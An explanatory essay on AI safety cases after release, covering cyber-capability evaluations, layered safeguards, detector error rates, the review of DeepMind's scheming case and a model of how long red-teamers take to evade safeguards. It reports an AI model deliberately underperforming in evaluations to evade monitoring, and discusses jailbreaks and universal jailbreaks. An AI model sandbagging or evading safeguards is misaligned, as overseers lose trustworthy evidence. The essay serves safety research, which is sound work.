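# Safety Cases After Release: Monitoring, Incident Response and the Detection of Prohibited Cyber Requests

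## What is a safety case, and which safeguards operate after release?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, license or buy the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries had shown safety by following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine whether the whole system was safe. Researchers, governments and some developers have since taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

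A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and the setting in which the argument holds. For a village footbridge, the claim might be that the bridge will carry walkers without giving way. As evidence, the engineers loaded the deck with sandbags weighing as much as eighty adults, and it held. The argument is that only forty adults fit on the deck, so walkers can never put more than half the tested load on it. The setting is foot traffic only, with an inspection each spring. If a farmer drives a tractor across, or the village stops inspecting the timbers, the case no longer covers the bridge, even if the sandbag test was sound.

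Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model claims that each year, the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant monitors activity and passes suspected violations to a member of staff. The developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and must write a new case once the model improves beyond that allowance.

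The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers are to treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. The claim must also be about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and a reviewer would still have to ask what the tests imply about harm.

It is uncertain how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are effective, and cite critics who think they breed false confidence, although most practitioners rate them well. Their effectiveness is even less certain for AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, conceded that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe. For now, developers can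 write only partial cases that leave some questions open.

### Two arguments about cyber risk

A developer who wants to show that a model will not cause serious harm through cyberattacks can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause it, even if somebody tries. This is an inability argument. Or the developer can concede that the model could help an attacker and argue that protective measures keep the risk low, which is a safeguards argument. (Buhl and colleagues mention another possibility, that the system would not use its capabilities to do harm. That concerns the model's own conduct more than the people who might misuse it.)

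*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lays out a cyber inability argument. The developer writes down threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. One threat model might describe a criminal with modest skills who uses the AI model to break into a small company. From each threat model the developer derives proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a simulated network. The developer then sets the test conditions, runs the tests and connects the results to the main claim. If the AI model fails the proxy tasks, and the tasks are no harder than the real attack, the developer can infer that the model could not carry out the attack either.

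Such an argument depends on the model failing tests, but failures are hard to interpret because the testers may have given the model too little time or prompted it badly. Success is much easier to interpret. If a model completes a fair proxy task, the argument loses part of its support, and no number of failures on other tasks can restore it.

### Why the leading models have outgrown the inability argument

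OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under a company policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- With no human intervening, the model can find flaws that nobody knew about, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them. An exploit is a program or technique that turns a flaw into a way in.
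- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

From February 2026 on, OpenAI had rated earlier models "High", one level below "Critical". In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. From then on it could not make an inability argument for the model, because that argument requires the developer to rule the capability out. On September 1 the company concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra.

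The company's evidence came from benchmarks and expert trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because a model's training data may include older flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in one piece of browser software. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In the expert trials, it took over a browser that its makers had hardened against the usual methods of attack.

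Irregular, an outside testing firm, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, which the firm considered a meaningful risk to real systems, but that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The two verdicts may rest on different meanings of "hardened", a term that neither of OpenAI's conditions defines.

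More evidence came in December from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent works alone through many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a way in built by AISI. AISI then made harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models compromised the hardest of these in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to do.

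Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and planted no route for the models to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The five hours in the headline refers to the single fastest run.

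Several conditions made the test easier than a real break-in. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. However, the models had no internet access, which if anything made their work harder.

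AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. This makes the test less useful for predicting what a criminal could do with the public version. But switching off the safeguards is right for testing an inability argument, because a failure caused only by a filter would support a safeguards argument instead. OpenAI said that AISI had disabled the classifiers in earlier range tests to measure underlying capability.

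At least for cyber risk, a developer releasing a model of this class has to base its safety case on safeguards. The evidence does not support even the narrower inability argument that these models can beat an unmonitored network but would be caught by an alert security team. Zero Energy cannot settle whether a team would catch them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on challenges in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so stealth had not improved along with other capabilities. But a model that succeeds about half the time can still evade detection, and AISI regards its own result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

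### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a model like Astra to write a working exploit for a flaw in a common mail server. The request is dual use, meaning that it is useful to both attackers and defenders. A thief could send it in the same words as a tester hired by the server's owner to prove that the flaw matters.

The first safeguard is access control, which determines who may use the model and in which version. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Before release, a developer can check whether its vetting turns away fraudulent applicants, but not whether the people it admits will stay honest.

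The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This layer is the easiest to test in advance, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. If attempts were independent, a person who made eight would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and these prompts were chosen to be hard, but the risk from repeated attempts is why no developer relies on refusals alone.

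Classifiers are automatic systems, separate from the model, that label a text as allowed or not allowed. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can stop the exchange while it is in progress. Checks that happen early enough to stop the model are called runtime monitoring. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that analyze the model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Developers can test all of these before release, using sample traffic and red teams (people or programs employed to look for failures), but the results are only reliable to the extent that the samples resemble what users later send.

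If the mail-server request passes all these layers, the user has the exploit, and the remaining layers cannot take it back. They can limit what that user does next and what others do using the same method.

Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored records after an exchange has ended. It often covers many conversations, which may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single message. A developer can test it on staged records, but these reflect only the kinds of abuse the developer expects.

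Account enforcement means the developer warns, restricts or bans the user. As an intermediate step, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Before release, a developer can easily verify that this restriction works, but it can't learn how many banned users will return under new names.

Incident response means finding out how a safeguard failed, containing the damage and repairing the fault. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for newly found jailbreaks. A company can rehearse its response with drills, which show how fast staff act once they know of a problem but not how long a real one would go unnoticed. Buhl and colleagues at AISI describe a hypothetical incident in which somebody posts a jailbreak on social media. The response team checks whether the safety case from the time of release anticipated this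 kind of failure, then decides whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient.

Post-deployment measures are the steps a developer can take after release to keep risk low. They consist mostly of monitoring, enforcement, incident response and the corrections that follow from these. Whether a safety case should rely on them is disputed.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Classifiers and monitors miss some harmful cases and wrongly flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Making a detector stricter raises both rates, and with dual-use requests this means interrupting more of defenders' legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 1 announcement, two days before Astra's release, that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately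 intended, and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no evident link to security. The announcement gave no rate for those interruptions, so the 91.5% has no matching figure for harmless requests.

A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. In an invented example, a service handles a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000, or 100 in total, are harmful. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Staff then face 10,089 flags, of which only about one in 112 is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% improves that to about one in 12, but the detector still misses the same 10 harmful requests.

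A developer can estimate a detector's recall and false-positive rate before release, using examples it has collected or written. The base rate of harmful requests depends on who uses the model, so the developer can estimate it only from real traffic. Even then the estimate is rough, because the detector's count leaves out the harmful requests it fails to detect.

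## Should a safety case continue after release?

A developer can learn the base rate of harmful requests only from real traffic, so a safety case that it finishes on release day is missing a number it needs. The general argument for continuing the case after release has a similar shape:

1. The risk from a model depends on its users, the tools they connect to it and the skill of attackers, as well as on the model itself.
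2. Users, tools and attackers change after release.
3. Therefore, evidence that the developer gathered before release will at some point stop supporting the claim that the model is safe enough.

### Does the argument hold?

The first premise has good support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can change a system's risk while the model stays the same, such as the way people prompt it, the documents it retrieves and the software it can operate.

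The premise matters less for an inability argument. If a model could not produce a working exploit for anyone, who was asking would hardly matter, although better tools might still let it do more. A safeguards argument depends far more on people outside the company. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, for example, was measured on one set of jailbreaks, and attackers will write others. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, conclude that because jailbreaks keep developing, tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause.

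One objection to the second premise is that the model may not change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a company trains a model, freezes its weights (the numerical values that training sets), tests it and releases it. A frozen model does not learn from its users, so a test result remains valid until the next update.

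The essay contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing during use. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less. The tests from before release then no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody has attacked it. According to the essay, continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models in January 2026.

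A valid test result is not enough, even if the model's weights stay frozen, because a safety case concerns harm. The same model becomes more dangerous when somebody publishes a jailbreak for it or builds better hacking software around it. Products also change soon after release, as when GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months. Lee and colleagues add that a company that builds on somebody else's model may get no notice of an update.

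Some changes reduce the risk. Software makers fix the flaws that a model can find, and the model's developer may improve its filters. So the second premise shows that old evidence may no longer apply, but not that the risk has grown.

A developer can, however, allow for some change in advance, as Buhl and colleagues do by including a year of improvement in their sketch. This takes much less work than constantly rewriting the safety case, but somebody still has to test the system again after release to notice when the allowance runs out. The allowance also covers only what the model can do. It doesn't cover attackers getting better at evading filters, since they matter little to the inability argument in the sketch.

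A safety case should therefore continue after release, but in a limited sense. The developer has to state the conditions under which its case would no longer hold, and then keep checking whether they have arisen. Whether it should also revise the case continuously depends on how much work the revisions take and whether anyone learns from them.

### The whole-life view

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on a safety case should run from the start of development until the operator takes the system out of service. They say that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term from safety engineering but narrowed the practice to one decision, whether to release. Their main example is a 2024 framework by Clymer and co-authors, which focuses on deployment decisions and ties each case to a "deployment window".

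Feakins and colleagues compare frontier AI safety with aerospace. Engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine, but that test is one step among many, and their confidence comes mostly from decisions they made throughout the design process. A frontier developer who tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and calls it safe has skipped most of those steps.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the complaint is partly about emphasis. Some AI proposals do include monitoring after release, and Buhl and colleagues mention that in some settings companies keep a case up to date throughout a system's life. Much of the criticism concerns the early stages of development. Feakins and colleagues want a case to cover the choice of training data, for instance, and management's thinking about a new design before anyone builds it. They say less about the period after release. Their worked example,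 about weapons-related capabilities and deceptive models, includes a branch for controls after deployment, but they defend that branch mainly by pointing to established practice.

Those who want safety cases to continue after release have a strong argument from consistency. Advocates recommend safety cases for AI because other industries use them, so the recommendation loses its basis if developers leave out those industries' methods. This counts against anyone who relies on the comparison, but it does not show that the methods would work for AI. Lee and colleagues explain why they might not. Engineers write aircraft software to a specification and freeze it after certification, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities after training and then keep changing the system. Lee and colleagues see this as a reason to update the case more often, because each change can invalidate older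 evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Bowen and colleagues for treating a safety case as something a developer confirms once, "at which point testing can stop". The original passage is less objectionable than this suggests. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. They consider the objection that tests exist to support a safety case, so one convincing case is enough, and they reject it. They take only a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, and they do not discuss monitoring after release in this passage.

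Bowen and colleagues answer the objection by saying that tests should also help a company plan. Measuring refusals is useful even for a harmless model, because a more capable successor may need the same safeguards. A well-guarded model should still be tested for dangerous capabilities, since its safeguards may fail. Feakins and colleagues have a direct reply to anyone who still holds the view that Bowen and colleagues reject. When the Ministry of Defence puts hardware or software into service, they write, it keeps re-evaluating its plans for dealing with problems until it retires the system.

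### Paper safety: the Nimrod aircraft

British military aviation, where a safety case is supposed to last as long as the aircraft, also produced one of the best-known safety case failures. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In a speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled that the military had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case in 2004–05 and received a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe. The case, which he called "paper safety", missed obvious risks.

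The Nimrod entered service in 1969, so the people who wrote its safety case had decades of flying and maintenance to learn from. Yet Haddon-Cave lists a lack of input from operators and a failure to consider the aircraft's age among the case's faults. Evidence from service should reveal both operators' experience and the effects of age. A rule that AI developers must continue their safety cases could fail in the same way if a company collects monitoring data every month but never lets the data affect its conclusion.

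In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research says he thinks that asking researchers to write a safety case harms their judgement, because it makes them argue for safety. He expects the company to want a case that makes it look good, and to probably go ahead even if nobody can write a convincing one. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which would gather the evidence for and against serious risk without having to reach a verdict. The reports would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and questions that the evidence cannot settle.

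Greenblatt considers the main counterargument, that a company required only to report evidence no longer has to show that going ahead is safe, and can avoid bad news by not looking for it. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs to the developer. He also wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it. But he expects that in practice, emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

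Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing the narrowed version of a safety case, and that in safety engineering a case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the worry, because the Nimrod case came from an industry that already accepted the broader idea. Changing the name may not help much either. Haddon-Cave's review recommended the name "Risk Cases", which resembles Greenblatt's proposal, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

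Continuing a case after release could make the bias worse or better. A company that earns money from a released model has a stronger incentive than before to conclude that the model is still safe. But release also brings evidence that the company did not choose, some of it public, such as a jailbreak that somebody posts online. That evidence is harder to dismiss if the company has written down beforehand which events would count against its case.

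### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked for this and more in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examined a case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind held that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It tested the model for both and concluded that the model lacked what it would need.

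This was an inability argument about the model's own conduct, so the test results provide little evidence about criminals who use a model to attack others. But the reviewers' questions about how long the case would remain valid also apply to cyber misuse.

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind gave a clarification at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then examined the logic, worked out how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and judged how strongly the tests supported the claims. Finally, it wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails.

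Some of the problems the reviewers found were basic. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

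They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Nobody had concealed the update, which went through a privileged channel, and ordinary checks failed to stop it. The incident also supports extending safety cases past release, because the damage came from a later change to a product the company had already validated.

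DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that nothing measurable stood behind this limit. They also pointed out that DeepMind, like any developer, was working to improve abilities such as planning and understanding what people think, which make a model more useful but also better at deception. The company was therefore weakening its own argument as it improved its product. To keep a case valid, the reviewers want a developer to specify at least:

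- **Re-evaluation triggers**, which are events that oblige the developer to reassess the case. Examples are a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats.
- **Monitoring and feedback**, meaning a process for collecting near misses, odd behaviour and shifts in test results, and for using them to revise the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk.
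- **Validity boundaries**, which say for which model version, setting and level of capability the case holds.

In a safety case about cyber misuse, a trigger might be the discovery of a jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack, and a boundary might be the group of users with access to the model's advanced cyber functions. The next section describes how a developer can write such conditions into the argument.

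The review is limited evidence because it covers only one case, and the reviewers held that case to the standard of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may not have intended. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. But their point about boundaries applies whatever the purpose of the case, because no one, including the developer, can tell when a case has lapsed if it has no measurable limit.

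### The cost of updating, and a way to reduce it

The same review shows how much time frequent updating could take, since a single round lasted three months. At that pace, if a case covers only four months, an outside team that begins on the first day will finish with one month left, and the developer will still have to answer its criticisms. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster cycle is possible.

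Long documents make the problem worse. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, safety cases in the offshore energy industry now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. An AI company that rewrote a document that long after every update would probably be safe only on paper, because nobody would have time to think about the contents.

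One solution is to revise only the parts of the safety case that a change affects. Cârlan and co-authors proposed a system for this in 2024, which Lee and colleagues summarise. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check, called Checkable Safety Arguments, and connects claims in it to safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken throughout the system's use. When the state of the system changes, the software helps to identify what needs revision, but people still have to decide what the change means.

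In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its filter stops at least 95% of prohibited cyber requests. Staff test the filter every week with new staged requests, and one week it stops only 88%. Software that links the test results to the safety case marks the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depends on it, but leaves other parts of the case unchanged, such as those about vetting users. Staff can then repair the filter, restrict access or withdraw the claim. Without that link, the 88% result might have appeared only in an engineering report while the 95% claim remained in the safety case.

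Cârlan and co-authors demonstrated their system on a template for a cyber safety case. The demonstration shows that the bookkeeping can work, but not that a company would choose the right things to measure or act on an unwelcome measurement.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) addresses the choice of measurements for autonomous systems. It sets out the argument for using indicators to keep a safety case valid through a product's life, then looks for defeaters, or reasons that argument might fail. To address these, it proposes a second set of indicators that check the arguments that rely on the first.

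Cyber misuse shows why a second set of indicators is necessary. Suppose the first indicator is the number of prohibited requests that the filter catches in real traffic. If attackers learn to make their requests look harmless, this number falls, and a company could easily mistake the fall for good news. A second indicator, based on staged requests that staff know to be prohibited, would show whether the filter was missing them. This check works only if the staged requests resemble what attackers currently send, so someone has to keep studying the attackers.

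### Can later monitoring make up for weak testing?

A promise to keep monitoring could also make a developer less careful before release. A developer in a hurry might skip a difficult test and say that monitoring will catch any problem. For cyber misuse this is a poor excuse, because monitoring cannot take back an exploit that an attacker already has. Without an earlier test result to compare with its monitoring data, the developer also could not tell whether a safeguard was getting worse or had never worked.

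The evidence available on release day should be enough to justify the release. Later evidence can lead the developer to widen or withdraw access. Nobody can measure the base rate of prohibited requests in advance, but a developer can assume a pessimistic figure at first and open the model to a small group. OpenAI began that way with Astra's advanced cyber functions. Figures from such a group need caution because vetted users are unlikely to behave like the general public.

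In November 2026 Anthropic gave an example of a company holding back a release because its filters were not good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei says the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

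Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause on general release. Johnson's article does not distinguish this pause from a second decision that Amodei announced in the same essay, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei linked the training delay to security and alignment, and said that no specific incident had caused it.

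The pause on release is the more relevant of the two because it concerned the kind of classifier that a safeguards argument needs. Anthropic could have released the models and promised to improve the classifiers while people used them, but it chose to wait despite the commercial cost. Amodei's wording also ties the standard to capability, so classifiers that are good enough for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, even if they perform as well as before. A developer therefore cannot simply reuse its last model's safeguards argument for its next model.

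The pause was voluntary, however, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough to end it. The passage about the pause gives neither the standard they must meet nor their measured performance, so an outsider cannot tell from it how far the classifiers fell short, or how close the models already on sale come to the same limit.

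## How can post-deployment measures be written into the argument?

To decide whether its classifiers are good enough, a developer needs a way to estimate harm from test results and a rule for what to do if that estimate rises after release. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that needed research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed answer, setting out the whole argument for a hypothetical developer.

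AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them regularly, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Because the plan counts in the final judgement, a developer with excellent test results but no plan to repeat the tests would not pass.

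The hypothetical developer in the example sells access to an AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could give real help to somebody trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. The assistant runs on the developer's own servers, which lets the developer monitor requests, change the filters and revoke users' access. The attackers are novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available.

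### The claims

The top claim is that the safeguarded assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, called T. The developer can count the harm in deaths or in money. Three claims support this one:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- While the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below T.
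- The developer will keep the safeguards in place, and keep them effective, for as long as people can use the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues bring in post-deployment measures by breaking the claim about risk along the route into three smaller claims. The first is that the developer's evaluations give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead. The second is that this estimate is currently below T. The third is that whenever the developer sees the risk rising towards T, it brings the risk down within a month. If all three are true, the risk never reaches T, because the developer always has enough warning to respond.

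This claim contains numbers that can turn out to be wrong, so it commits the developer to more than continued monitoring. If a repair takes six weeks, the safety case has failed, even if nobody was harmed in the meantime.

The claim about repairs has the weakest support in the example. Clymer and colleagues cite only the developer's own policies as evidence, and a rule that staff must act within a month does not show that they can. Clymer and colleagues do suggest that developers rehearse the response before release, but a record of how long past repairs took would be better evidence than a rehearsal.

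### Measuring how long evasion takes

The hypothetical developer uses most of the safeguards described earlier: refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks for new accounts, and bans. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on any jailbreaks it has found. It runs a red-team exercise to learn how much these measures hinder an attacker.

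Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. They keep the set from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the filters to the test. Red-team members then try to get useful answers to these requests, wording them however they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer). For each member, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards, a plot called the safeguard evasion cost curve.

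The curve is useful only if real attackers would do no better than the red team, so the developer tries to make the red team stronger. It hires people with a record of evading safeguards and gives them at least as much information and money as a novice would have. The red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order. They earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to look good.

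Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its own red team, the members would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. So in the main exercise, the developer only tells members when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. Another red team estimates this penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that a red team cannot use. For example, if a replacement account takes two days to obtain and a member would have lost ten accounts, the developer adds 20 days to that member's time.

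For the results to apply to real use, the model must also behave the same way in tests as with customers. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this. Helping novices was unlikely to serve any aims the model had of its own, and language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Newer evidence weakens the second reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. This shows only that Astra can do so when instructed, but a developer who copied the 2025 argument today would have to rely on the first reason alone.

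The same document contains a curve similar to the evasion curve. OpenAI let automated attackers adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and plotted how often the model resisted every one of a given number of attempts. That test covered the model without its classifiers. In other exercises, OpenAI attacked the model and its safeguards together, and one part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a type of AI chip. The next step of the argument requires effort to be measured in days or weeks of a person's time, and neither attempts nor chip-hours convert easily into that.

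### From evasion time to expected harm

Uplift is the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could already get. Clymer and colleagues measure it as the expected yearly harm with the safeguarded model, Rₛ, minus the expected yearly harm with no model, R₀:

U = Rₛ − R₀

The two terms have the same form, with t running from zero upwards:

Rₛ = a × D × ∫ pₛ(t) f(t) dt

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

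The symbols mean the following:

- a is the number of attempts expected in a year. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t is the time that an attacker puts into an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of that time, which describes how persistent attackers are.
- pₛ(t) is the chance of success after time t with the safeguarded model, and p₀(t) is the chance with no model. A third curve, pᵤ(t), gives the chance with an unsafeguarded model.

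The integral weights the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who would spend that long, then adds up the results to get the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm.

Experts estimate a, D, f and p₀, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate pᵤ. The red team's results are needed only to get from pᵤ to pₛ:

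pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests an attacker would make per day to an unsafeguarded model, and E(r) is the total time, in days, needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Without safeguards, an attacker gets through r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later, so the success curve shifts to the right. E(r) is random because some people evade the safeguards sooner than others.

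The published equation for R₀ has pᵤ where, by the definitions, it should have p₀. This is almost certainly a misprint, so the form given above uses p₀. Safeguards can only delay an attacker in this model, so pₛ is never higher than pᵤ. If R₀ used pᵤ, the uplift would be zero or negative for every safeguarded AI model, however dangerous.

In an invented example, an attack takes 300 requests. An attacker making 10 requests a day needs 30 days with an unsafeguarded model, but 90 with a safeguarded one because evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. Of 100 people who start in a given year, 40 would persist for 30 days but only 5 for 90, so the safeguards cut the number who make all 300 requests from 40 to 5.

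To estimate the harm, suppose that half of the people who reach that point succeed, nobody succeeds earlier, and each success costs victims $10 million. Without any model, the same work takes 120 days and 2 in 100 people finish it.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist, out of 100 | Successes | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 2 | 1 | $10 million | – |
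| Unsafeguarded model | 30 | 40 | 20 | $200 million | $190 million |
| Safeguarded model | 90 | 5 | 2.5 | $25 million | $15 million |

If the developer has set T at $50 million a year, it may release the safeguarded model but not the unsafeguarded one.

The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are, which no red team can measure, so experts have to estimate it from judgement. If 15 people in 100 would keep going for 90 days instead of 5, the safeguarded model would lead to 7.5 successes and an uplift of $65 million, well above T, even though the safeguards had not changed. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They advise developers to choose pessimistic values, but warn that overly pessimistic estimates raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

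How the 60 days are spent also matters. If each of the 300 requests takes about five hours of fresh work, a published trick saves the next attacker very little time. But if the attacker spent almost all 60 days finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for practically any prohibited request, publishing it cuts the next attacker's evasion time to nearly zero. The number who persist then rises from 5 back to 40, so a safeguard that tested well at release can suddenly lose nearly all its value.

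### Three policies and a grace period

The invented developer therefore follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests both the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. After release, it keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.
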